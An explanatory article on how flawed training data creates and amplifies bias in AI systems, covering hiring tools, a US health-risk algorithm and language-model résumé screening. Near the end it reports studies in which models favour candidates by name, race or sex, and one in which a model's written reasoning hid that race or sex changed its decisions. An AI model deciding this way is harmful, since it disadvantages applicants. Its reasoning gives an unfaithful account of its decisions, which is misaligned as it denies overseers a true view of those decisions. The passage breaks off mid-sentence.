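# How flawed training data produces and amplifies bias in AI systems: hiring tools, face recognition and news feeds

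## Training data, bias and amplification

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. These examples, such as past job applications, labelled photographs or records of what people clicked on, are called training data. The program picks up whatever patterns the examples contain, including ones its developers never wanted, and the consequences can affect one rejected applicant, a whole group or a society. Three cases are often cited. Amazon dropped a recruiting tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Google's photo software and other companies' face-analysis products made worse errors on darker-skinned faces. Critics say social-media feeds enclose users in filter bubbles, personalised selections of content that narrow what people see towards what they already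 prefer.

Biased data partly explains the bias in hiring tools, face recognition and news feeds. But this usual explanation groups together several faults that arise at different points and need different fixes.

### How a model learns from examples

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a bank loan as its running example. A lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record contains features, the facts the model takes as input, such as income, occupation and existing debts. It also contains a label, the answer the model should learn to predict, which in this case is whether the borrower repaid. The lender's engineers might train the model on 600 records, use 100 to compare versions of it, and keep 300 for a final test.

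The model starts as a formula with arbitrary weights on income, occupation and debt. It turns each borrower's features into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means certain repayment. A loss function measures how far off the score is. With squared error, a score of 0.8 for somebody who repaid gives a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while the same score for somebody who defaulted gives a loss of 0.8² = 0.64. The training program averages these losses over the 600 borrowers, shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats until the average stops falling. In symbols, it looks for the function f that minimizes the average of J(f(x), y), where x is the features, y is the label and J is the loss.

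This procedure doesn't check whether the labels were fair or whether they measure what the lender cares about. Because the target is an average, small groups have little effect on it. Suppose 30 of the 600 borrowers are recent immigrants. A model that misjudges 10% of the other 570 and 40% of the immigrants makes 57 + 12 = 69 mistakes. Its overall error rate of 11.5% looks respectable despite the 40% rate for immigrants.

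### Scores, thresholds and errors

To turn a score into a decision, the lender has to pick a threshold and approve applicants who score above it. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are approved. A false positive is a wrong approval, here a loan to somebody who will not repay, and a false negative is a wrong refusal, here of somebody who would have repaid. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lenders and applicants will disagree about which mistake is worse.

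Unequal error rates between groups do not by themselves prove that the data was flawed. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulated 20,000 people in two equal groups, with an outcome that occurred for 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. They built the scores so that a given score meant the same probability of the outcome in both groups. With a single threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome who still got a positive answer) was 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second. The false negative rates were 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 brought its error rates roughly level with the first group's, but it also reduced the share of that group's positive answers that were correct from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%.

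Better engineering will not remove this constraint, because it is mathematical. If the outcome is more common in one group, no imperfect model can equalise the two error rates and the reliability of a positive answer across groups. The calculation is based on the 50% and 30% figures being correct, but in real records such figures may themselves result from unfair treatment or poor measurement.

### Two senses of "bias"

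In statistics, "bias" means a tendency to err in one direction. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is biased, and weighing more people on it does not correct the error. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) uses the word strictly in this sense, so it never counts a real and properly measured difference between two populations as bias, however unfair the difference may be.

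In most public argument about AI, "bias" means unfair treatment of a group. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an AI system's inclination for or against a person or group, especially in a way considered unfair. Specialists disagree about the meaning. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) analysed the abstracts of 6,520 articles and found whole lines of work that treat bias as a setting to tune. Some computer-vision researchers, for example, deliberately add a bias towards the centre of an image because people tend to look there.

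A system can be biased in the moral sense without being biased in the statistical sense. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use this figure to ask whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women. A search engine that did so would make no statistical error, but whether it would be fair is a matter of judgement. Google had by then changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

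### Copying a skew, enlarging it, adding a new one

Suppose a lender's records show that 60% of borrowers from the north of a city repaid and 40% of those from the south, and that location is the model's only useful feature. The scores that minimise average squared error are then 0.6 for every northerner and 0.4 for every southerner, which reproduces the skew exactly. If the lender approves only applicants who score above 0.5, every northerner gets a loan and no southerner does, so a 20-point gap in repayment rates becomes a 100-point gap in approval rates. A lender who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose a milder rule, because this one is right 60% of the time, while a lottery that approved 60% of northerners and 40% of southerners would be right 52% of the time.

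Researchers call this enlargement "bias amplification." *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of students who are learning English, defines it as a larger gap between groups in the model's predictions than in the training data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the same tendency in models that predict rearrest, where training for accuracy leads the models to treat traits that correlate with being Black as signs of high risk. The paper also predicts that most AI models used for decisions will be more biased than their data. That seems too broad, because in the loan example the scores do not enlarge the gap, and amplification occurs only when the threshold is applied.

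Training data alone does not determine how skewed a model's output is. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines diffusion models, image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step, and reports that changing the settings of those steps changes how much bias appears, without retraining. *Position* (2026), which argues for closer study of what happens during training, states that a developer cannot make the share of women in a model's output match official US labour statistics by setting the same share in the training data, and that no existing training method produces that match.

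A model can also have a bias that its training data lacked. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), large language models, the systems behind chatbots, prefer text written by language models to text written by people. The paper describes the training data as an unlikely source of this preference, but the support for that inference is weaker than the evidence for the preference itself.

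### Where flaws enter the data

Suresh and Guttag sort the sources of harm by the stage at which they arise, and the 2021 version of their framework lists seven. Historical, representation and measurement bias concern the data. The other four come later: aggregation bias (one model for groups that need different ones), learning bias (training choices that widen performance gaps), evaluation bias (tests on unrepresentative examples) and deployment bias (use for a purpose the designers did not intend). The categories overlap, and one system can have several of these biases.

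Historical bias is skew in data that accurately records an unequal past. Word embeddings, a standard example, are lists of numbers that a program computes from large bodies of text to represent the meanings of words. In these embeddings, "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men. Embeddings built from one decade's text carry that decade's stereotypes, and sampling more of the same text would only record the pattern more precisely.

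Representation bias arises when some groups are scarce in the data. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on the collection did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. The problem can occur even when the sample accurately reflects the population. If pregnant women make up 5% of both the population and a medical dataset, the model still has little data on them to learn from, and because training minimises the average error across all patients, errors on such a small group have little effect.

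Measurement bias arises when a proxy, something measured in place of what the developer wants to know, fits some groups less well than others. If a company inspects one factory more strictly than another, it will record more mistakes there even if the work is equally good. It may then inspect that factory more strictly still, which starts a feedback loop. Arrests are a similar proxy for crime, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

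That makes the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, hard to settle. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Suresh and Guttag attribute the gap to mismeasured proxies. But the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues shows that different rates of recorded reoffending alone would produce such a gap, and those rates depend on policing. The false positive rates alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

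Developers often pay people to label examples, and these annotators' judgements enter the data too. Suresh and Guttag count this as measurement bias, while Darapaneni and colleagues list it separately. Their example is a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which annotators marked tweets in African-American English as toxic far more often than tweets with the same meaning in standard English. Moderation models trained on those labels were then more likely to label Black users' posts as toxic.

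The three cases involve different kinds of bias. Darapaneni and colleagues class Amazon's recruiting tool as historical bias because the company had hired mostly men, though Amazon never published the label from which the tool learned. Errors on darker-skinned faces are the standard example of representation bias, although Suresh and Guttag called it only a likely cause of the errors in commercial face-analysis software. News feeds raise a question of measurement because they treat clicks as a sign of interest, but clicks also depend on where an item appears on the screen, as Jarrahi and colleagues note of search engines.

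The distinctions help predict which repairs will work. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague, whose model rates female job candidates too low, also collects more examples of women, but his model doesn't improve. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

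### A health algorithm that predicted spending

Outsiders can rarely check such a diagnosis, because companies keep their training data and labels private. For their 2019 paper *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the inputs, outputs and label of a commercial system in daily use. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The system was used to find patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. It automatically flagged patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

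The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the scores did not reflect health equally well. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less of the care they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in medicine,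 and doctors' perceptions. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even without any amplification in training. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

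| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients and modestly reduced the model's ability to identify expensive patients. A larger increase in the same study, from 17.7% to 46.5%, came from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, so the increase measures the size of the disparity.

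Doctors had a say in enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They made up 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 29.2% in one that picked those with the worst predicted health.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it misses undiagnosed illness. But laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure. After the researchers approached the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health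 and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

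## Amazon's recruiting tool and learning from past applicants

Almost everything the public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters report of October 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Its sources were five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously. Nobody outside Amazon has examined the tool the way Obermeyer and colleagues examined the health algorithm.

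### What Reuters reported

Amazon began building the programs in 2014, shortly before a hiring spree that more than tripled its global workforce. The team, based at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh, grew to about a dozen people. It wanted software that would search the web for candidates worth recruiting. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One of the five sources said managers hoped to feed in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire those people.

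The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models were trained on résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It favoured candidates who described themselves with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing code.

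The tool gave little weight to coding skills because such models learn from differences between successful and unsuccessful applicants. If 90% of both groups list a programming language, that entry doesn't help distinguish them, and training gives it a weight near zero even if the skill is essential to the job. The model has to rely on less common terms, including stylistic word choices, some of which differ between men and women.

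Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, the models could still have sorted people in other discriminatory ways. Executives lost hope for the project, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles from databases. One source said Amazon had since formed a new team in Edinburgh to try again with a focus on diversity.

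Besides showing gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and by the end the results were almost random. The sources blamed problems with the underlying data but did not describe them. The large number of terms may have contributed. If none of 50,000 terms had any real connection with success, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still pick out about 2,500 of them. Dividing the work among 500 models would make this worse if each learned only from résumés for its own job and location.

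### Gaps in the evidence

It is unclear how much the tool affected anyone's chances of a job, and the Reuters story identifies no woman who lost one because of it. In the first version of the story, which Arab News (2018) printed under the same title, Amazon declined to comment on the tool and stressed its commitment to diversity. In the updated version, it added that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates." Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Both accounts could be true if recruiters used the tool to find people to approach and judged applicants by other means.

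Dastin gives no error rates either. The sources did not say how many stars a résumé lost for containing "women's", how women's ratings compared with men's overall, or how many of the 500 models showed the problem. They also did not say what label the models learned to predict, which could have been whether Amazon hired the person, how well the person later did in the job, or something else. Dastin reports only that the models learned from patterns in the résumés submitted.

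Later accounts often fill this gap without saying so. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), an American Civil Liberties Union commentary published two days after the report, describes the training data as the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers. Darapaneni and colleagues describe it as ten years of the company's hiring, in which the word "women's" predicted rejection. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also refers to hiring data, and says the tool learned from it to associate being male with success. Any of these descriptions may be right, but they imply different labels, and none of them is in the Reuters report.

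Other changes to the story make the failure look more clear-cut than it was. Darapaneni and colleagues write that the model found other proxies after Amazon removed the gendered terms, but Dastin's sources described this only as a risk. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) says the tool filtered out graduates of women's colleges, when it reportedly gave lower scores to graduates of two such colleges. Both that paper and Goodman present discrimination as the reason Amazon ended the project and omit the tool's nearly random results. Among the smaller errors, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* dates the end of the project to 2018, the year of the news report, and Silicon Republic's *It turns out Amazon's AI hiring tool discriminated against women* (2018) describes the five people familiar with the project as five machine-learning specialists.

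### Past decisions as labels

A model can learn a bias against women from past hiring decisions even when the records don't list applicants' sex. In an invented example, a company has records of 10,000 applicants. It hired 800 of the 8,000 men (10%) and 100 of the 2,000 women (5%). The word "women's" appears on 400 of the women's résumés, and the company hired 20 of those applicants. A model that learns to predict hiring from this word alone will give a résumé that contains it a 5% chance, and each of the other 9,600 résumés, which led to 880 hires, a 9.2% chance.

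With this label, the model marks down the word "women's" because the company hired women at a lower rate than men, not because fewer women applied. If the company had hired 10% of the women, as it did of the men, including 40 of the 400 with "women's" on their résumés, the word would make no difference to the prediction, even though men would still outnumber women four to one.

With a different label, a word's rarity alone could be enough to lower an applicant's score. Goodman describes software that looks for résumés resembling those in its training data. Only 4% of the résumés in the example contain "women's", so a program that rated applicants by how typical their résumés were could mark the word down even if women had done just as well as men.

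Job performance would be a third possible label, but its effect is harder to predict. If managers had demanded more of women than of men, the women they hired would tend to perform better, and a model trained on fair performance records might favour women. Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, expects the opposite. She argues that women in hostile workplaces have more difficulty succeeding, getting credit and winning promotion, so the records make them look less able. The larger effect would depend on the company and on who wrote the performance reviews.

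The case is usually described as historical bias, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls it "representation-driven inequity". The published facts do not settle which description is better, because it is unclear what the models were trained to do. If the label was whether an applicant was hired, historical bias fits better, though prejudiced hiring decisions would also be a poor measure of women's ability and so involve measurement bias. If the models looked for résumés like the ones they had seen, representation bias fits better.

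Specialists already knew of the general danger. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued that an algorithm is only as good as its data and can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers even if its programmers don't intend it. "Disparate impact" is the American legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, such as women. In July 2015, Barocas and Selbst explained their argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

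*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) begins with the choice of label. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good" in measurable terms. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each one may affect protected groups differently. The employer then supplies examples, which the computer must treat as correct. If managers have consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, the computer may learn to do the same. According to Dastin, Amazon noticed its own problem in 2015.

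The examples may also be a poor sample. Barocas and Selbst imagine a company with a few excellent older employees whose backgrounds differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. A model will mostly learn the traits of the younger group. The recorded details can also be too coarse. Employers weigh the reputation of an applicant's college heavily, though it may reveal little about job skills, and members of some protected groups attend the most reputable colleges at lower rates. Capable people from those groups then look the same on paper as less capable ones.

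An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to expose prejudice in the label, because the same managers made the decisions in the records held back for testing. In the invented example, a model that gives women a 5% chance correctly predicts what the company would have done, but the test doesn't measure whether the company was right.

Barocas and Selbst told the commission that such software could reduce discrimination by leaving less room for individual prejudice. They said some companies had diversified their workforces by using new sources of data to find skilled people without the usual credentials. Their objection was to the belief that data would remove human bias automatically. In the 2014 article, they added that when data records past discrimination, there is often no obvious way to adjust it.

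### Why deleting a word fails

Suppose the company in the example deletes "women's" from every résumé and trains the model again. The verb "executed" appears on 75% of the men's résumés and 25% of the women's. It has no connection with ability, and the company hired 10% of men and 5% of women whether or not they used it. But the word still predicts who got a job, because men used it more often and were hired more often.

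| Résumés | Men | Women | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 0 | 400 | 20 | 5.0% |
| Without "women's" | 8,000 | 1,600 | 880 | 9.2% |
| With "executed" | 6,000 | 500 | 625 | 9.6% |
| Without "executed" | 2,000 | 1,500 | 275 | 7.9% |

The verb works as a proxy for sex. Men wrote 92% of the résumés that contain it and 57% of those that do not. Because the company hired men at twice the rate of women, a group of résumés with a larger share of men has a higher hiring rate. In this example, if a term carries no other information, the hiring rate for résumés that contain it is 5% plus 5 percentage points times the share written by men.

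The gap between 9.6% and 7.9% is smaller than the one "women's" produced, but it affects more people, because 1,500 women lack the verb and the deleted word lowered the scores of 400. Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. Suppose there are three verbs with the same pattern, and that within each sex, using one doesn't make using the others more or less likely. About 3,375 men and 31 women use all three, and their hiring rate is 9.95%. About 125 men and 844 women use none of them, and their rate is 5.6%. Three ordinary verbs nearly restore the original gap between 10% and 5%, and Amazon's models had some 50,000 terms available.

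Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls this problem "redundant encodings", meaning that features a company has good reason to use can also carry information about sex or race. Two lawyers, Prince and Schwarcz, reach a similar conclusion in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, arguing that denying a model the intuitive proxies leads it to less intuitive ones. Those are harder to spot, and an engineer reading a list of terms would probably stop at "women's" but pass over "executed".

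Deleting every term that correlates with sex is a poor solution, because some of those terms are also relevant to the job. Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where a neutral-looking practice is useful at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. The verb in the example clearly qualifies, since all its predictive value comes from its link with sex. Real features are seldom so clear-cut. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon leave and found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. A long commute is a plausible reason to quit, but in segregated cities distance can also indicate race, and Evolv dropped it. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst know of no obvious rule for how strong a correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant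 a feature must be to justify keeping it.

A company can at least check whether a term predicts anything among men alone and among women alone. In the invented example, "executed" would fail this check. But the check requires a record of each applicant's sex, so a company that leaves sex out of its data to be fair makes this kind of proxy harder to find. Dastin does not say whether Amazon's engineers had such records, or whether "executed" and "captured" were related to the quality of an engineer's work.

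### Amplification and feedback

People often cite the Amazon case as evidence for two stronger claims, that the tool amplified bias and that it created a feedback loop. Goodman makes the first claim about big-data algorithms in general, predicting that they will "replicate and even magnify" society's biases unless people design and monitor them very carefully. Showing that Amazon's tool did so would require comparing the gap between men and women in its training data with the gap in its output (a later section covers how to measure this), but neither figure is public. At the time of the report, Amazon did not even disclose how many of its technical employees were women.

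A penalty on one word doesn't show whether the tool copied, enlarged or reduced the old skew. An earlier admissions program at St George's Hospital copied the staff's decisions and introduced no new bias, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. In the invented example, a model that uses only "executed" narrows the gap, because the verb is an imperfect guide to sex. Its average score is 9.2% for men and 8.3% for women, compared with actual hiring rates of 10% and 5%.

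The effect on women depends on how recruiters use the scores. If they interviewed only the people who used all three verbs, women would make up less than 1% of the shortlist, although they were 11% of past hires. Picking the top five of 100 résumés, as one of Dastin's sources said Amazon's managers wanted to do, would be a strict cut-off like the one that widened the gap between northerners and southerners in the loan example. But the sources said that recruiters never relied on the rankings alone. If the rankings were completely random, the share of women among the top-ranked candidates would have been roughly the same as among all candidates. But the rankings may have been unrelated to ability and still have followed gendered wording.

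The evidence for a feedback loop is weaker, so amplification is possible but unproven. Gebru names Amazon's tool among those that "create runaway feedback loops". In the process she describes, a model trained on past data favours people from the dominant group, who are then more likely to be hired and to succeed in a company that suits them. Their records become new training data, and the next version of the model favours the same group more strongly.

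For this to have happened at Amazon, the tool's recommendations would have had to change whom the company hired, and Amazon would have had to retrain the models on those hires. Dastin's sources said that recruiters saw the recommendations, but they did not say that these changed any decision or mention retraining on people the tool had helped to select. The project was also short compared with the decade of applications in the training data. The company noticed the problem within about a year of starting and had closed the team by early 2017. Gebru's account is a reasonable prediction of what could have happened if Amazon had relied on the tool for years, but there is evidence only of the initial bias.

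ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*, drawing on reporting by the news site Recode, describes a later Amazon system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. It compares applicants' résumés with those of high-performing current employees and aims to send promising applicants to an interview without involving a recruiter. An internal Amazon paper from 2021 stated that the model was about as precise as the manual process and was "not evidencing adverse impact". ERE points out that bias from earlier human hiring decisions could still carry over. The model's examples of success come only from people Amazon had already hired, so it has no direct evidence of how rejected applicants would have done.

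## Language models that screen job applicants

Amazon's team needed ten years of résumés to train its models. An employer can now paste a job description and a résumé into a chatbot and ask whether to interview the applicant, without supplying past hiring records. People usually attribute Amazon's failure to its history of mostly male applicants, but that explanation doesn't apply directly to these systems. Researchers have still found that many of the systems treat the same résumé differently when the name on it changes, though the researchers disagree about which names benefit.

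### Training without a hiring record

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. In terms of the loan example, the features are the words so far and the label is the next word, so the labels come from the text itself. The text includes job advertisements, biographies, novels and arguments about discrimination, but few records of who applied for a job and who got it.

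The developer then adjusts the model in a stage called post-training. People, or other models that follow written guidelines, grade the model's answers, and training changes its weights to make the kinds of answers that get high grades more likely. Developers use this stage to make a model follow instructions and to discourage prejudiced answers.

In the last stage, the employer gives the model a prompt, which contains the instructions and documents for a particular task. A prompt does not change the model's weights, but it can change the answer a great deal. If a model favours one group, the cause could lie at any of these stages. An employer could also train the model further on its own hiring decisions, which would recreate the problem Amazon had.

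### The paired test

Researchers look for such bias with a method that economists developed to study human recruiters. They make two copies of a résumé, change only the name, and compare the responses. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan received 50% more callbacks for names that suggested a White applicant than for names that suggested a Black one. A later study of 108 Fortune 500 firms found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on fourteen language models.

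The researchers gave each model an entry-level US job posting and one candidate's profile, and instructed it to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no. They ran 24,024 pairs of profiles through each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the candidate with the Black name. The gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than in the Fortune 500 study.

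Since the two copies are otherwise identical, a consistent gap must come from the name. It is harder to tell what about the name matters, because names also hint at age and class, and some are far more common than others. Comparing two names also doesn't show whether one lowers the score or the other raises it, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) includes a control résumé with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a name, male or female, and one Claude model scored a well-qualified résumé higher when it had a name of either gender. Comparing only male and female names could miss both effects.

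Real men and women also don't send identical résumés. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites earlier research in which women more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men more often used words such as "repaired" and "competed". These differences correlated with who got hired. A model could treat all names alike and still mark down résumés containing "volunteered", much as Amazon's tool reportedly rewarded those containing "executed". The paired test would not catch this because it keeps the wording fixed.

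Limited access also constrains this research. The studies described here tested general models, not commercial screening products such as those sold by Workday, which faces a class action in the US.

### Ranking résumés by similarity

A language model can also work as a search engine for résumés. Wilson and Caliskan tested three such models, all built on Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model. Each one turns a whole document into an embedding, or list of numbers. A program then ranks résumés by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the embeddings of a résumé and a job description point in the same direction. The researchers noted in Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025) that nobody had tuned the models on hiring data.

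The researchers took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, added names to the résumés, and used language models to select the 10% that best matched each job description. Every group had the same résumés, so an unbiased model would have selected each group equally often. The researchers ran one test for each combination of model and occupation. White names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names were selected more often in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. In direct comparisons with Black men, White men were selected more often in every test.

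The result for race depended on how the researchers chose the names. To reflect the US population, they had picked White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in ordinary text as the Black men's names. When they switched to White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from how often a name appeared in the training data, which is closer to representation bias than to a learned stereotype, though it would still disadvantage applicants with rare names. Age may also have affected the comparison with rare names, since White names such as Wilbert and Bennie may suggest an older applicant.

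The preferences did not match the actual make-up of each occupation. Female names did better in some tests for engineering jobs, although women held only 15.4% of the jobs in that category. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat White and male as a general default rather than applying a separate stereotype to each job.

### Chatbots that favour women

Tests of chatbots have more often found a preference for women. In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai summarise their *PNAS Nexus* study, in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned experience, education and skills at random, so that no group was better qualified on average. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above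 White men, White women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below.

Being Black therefore raised a woman's score by 0.16 points and lowered a man's by 0.30. Averaging over both sexes gives a penalty of about 0.07 points, which hides most of the pattern. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter for applicants near a threshold. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, the bias would raise Black women's chances by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4, both relative to White men's.

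In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same job. He used 70 professions and presented each pair twice, swapping the male and female names. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and each of the 22 favoured women by a statistically significant margin. When he replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced the labels between the sexes, the difference disappeared.

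The order of the CVs had a larger effect than the names. The models picked the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Rozado's design cancels out this effect, but an employer who runs each comparison only once would not. When the models scored each CV separately, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible. Rozado had language models write all the CVs, and the candidates for each job were about equally good, so a model forced to choose between them had little besides name and order to base its choice on. This differs from a first sift of hundreds of applicants but may resemble the choice among finalists.

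Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models they tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear gap. On race, nine of thirteen later models favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had no significant gap on either measure. These results are thin evidence for a trend across the industry, because the study included just one model from 2023 and only smaller models from Anthropic and Google.

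The finding for GPT-3.5 Turbo also conflicts with An's team's finding that it scored women higher. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and one asked for a yes or no while the other asked for a score. It isn't safe to call the model biased for or against women without saying what task it was given.

The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes a study that appears to conflict with Rozado's. The study used Indian job advertisements, and most of the open models it tested steered equally qualified women towards lower-wage roles. Both results could be true. The models Rozado tested favoured women more strongly in professions where women already hold a larger share of US jobs (a correlation of 0.48), so a model could prefer the woman in most head-to-head choices and still give women the biggest advantage in lower-paid jobs.

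### Realistic details bring the gap back

An employer can tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that this works in simple tests. With any of four anti-bias instructions in the prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

They then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in interview rates for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The results for sex were similar, but the gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

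Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. They suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the bias, but it was about as large after they deleted those statements. Nobody has explained why a company description would have this effect.

A recruiter would not have noticed the bias from reading the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names from résumés is not enough to prevent bias. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college alumni group, the models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown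 and Emory.

Changing the model's internal calculations worked better than instructions. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They did the same for sex. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation v to a neutral midpoint b along that direction:

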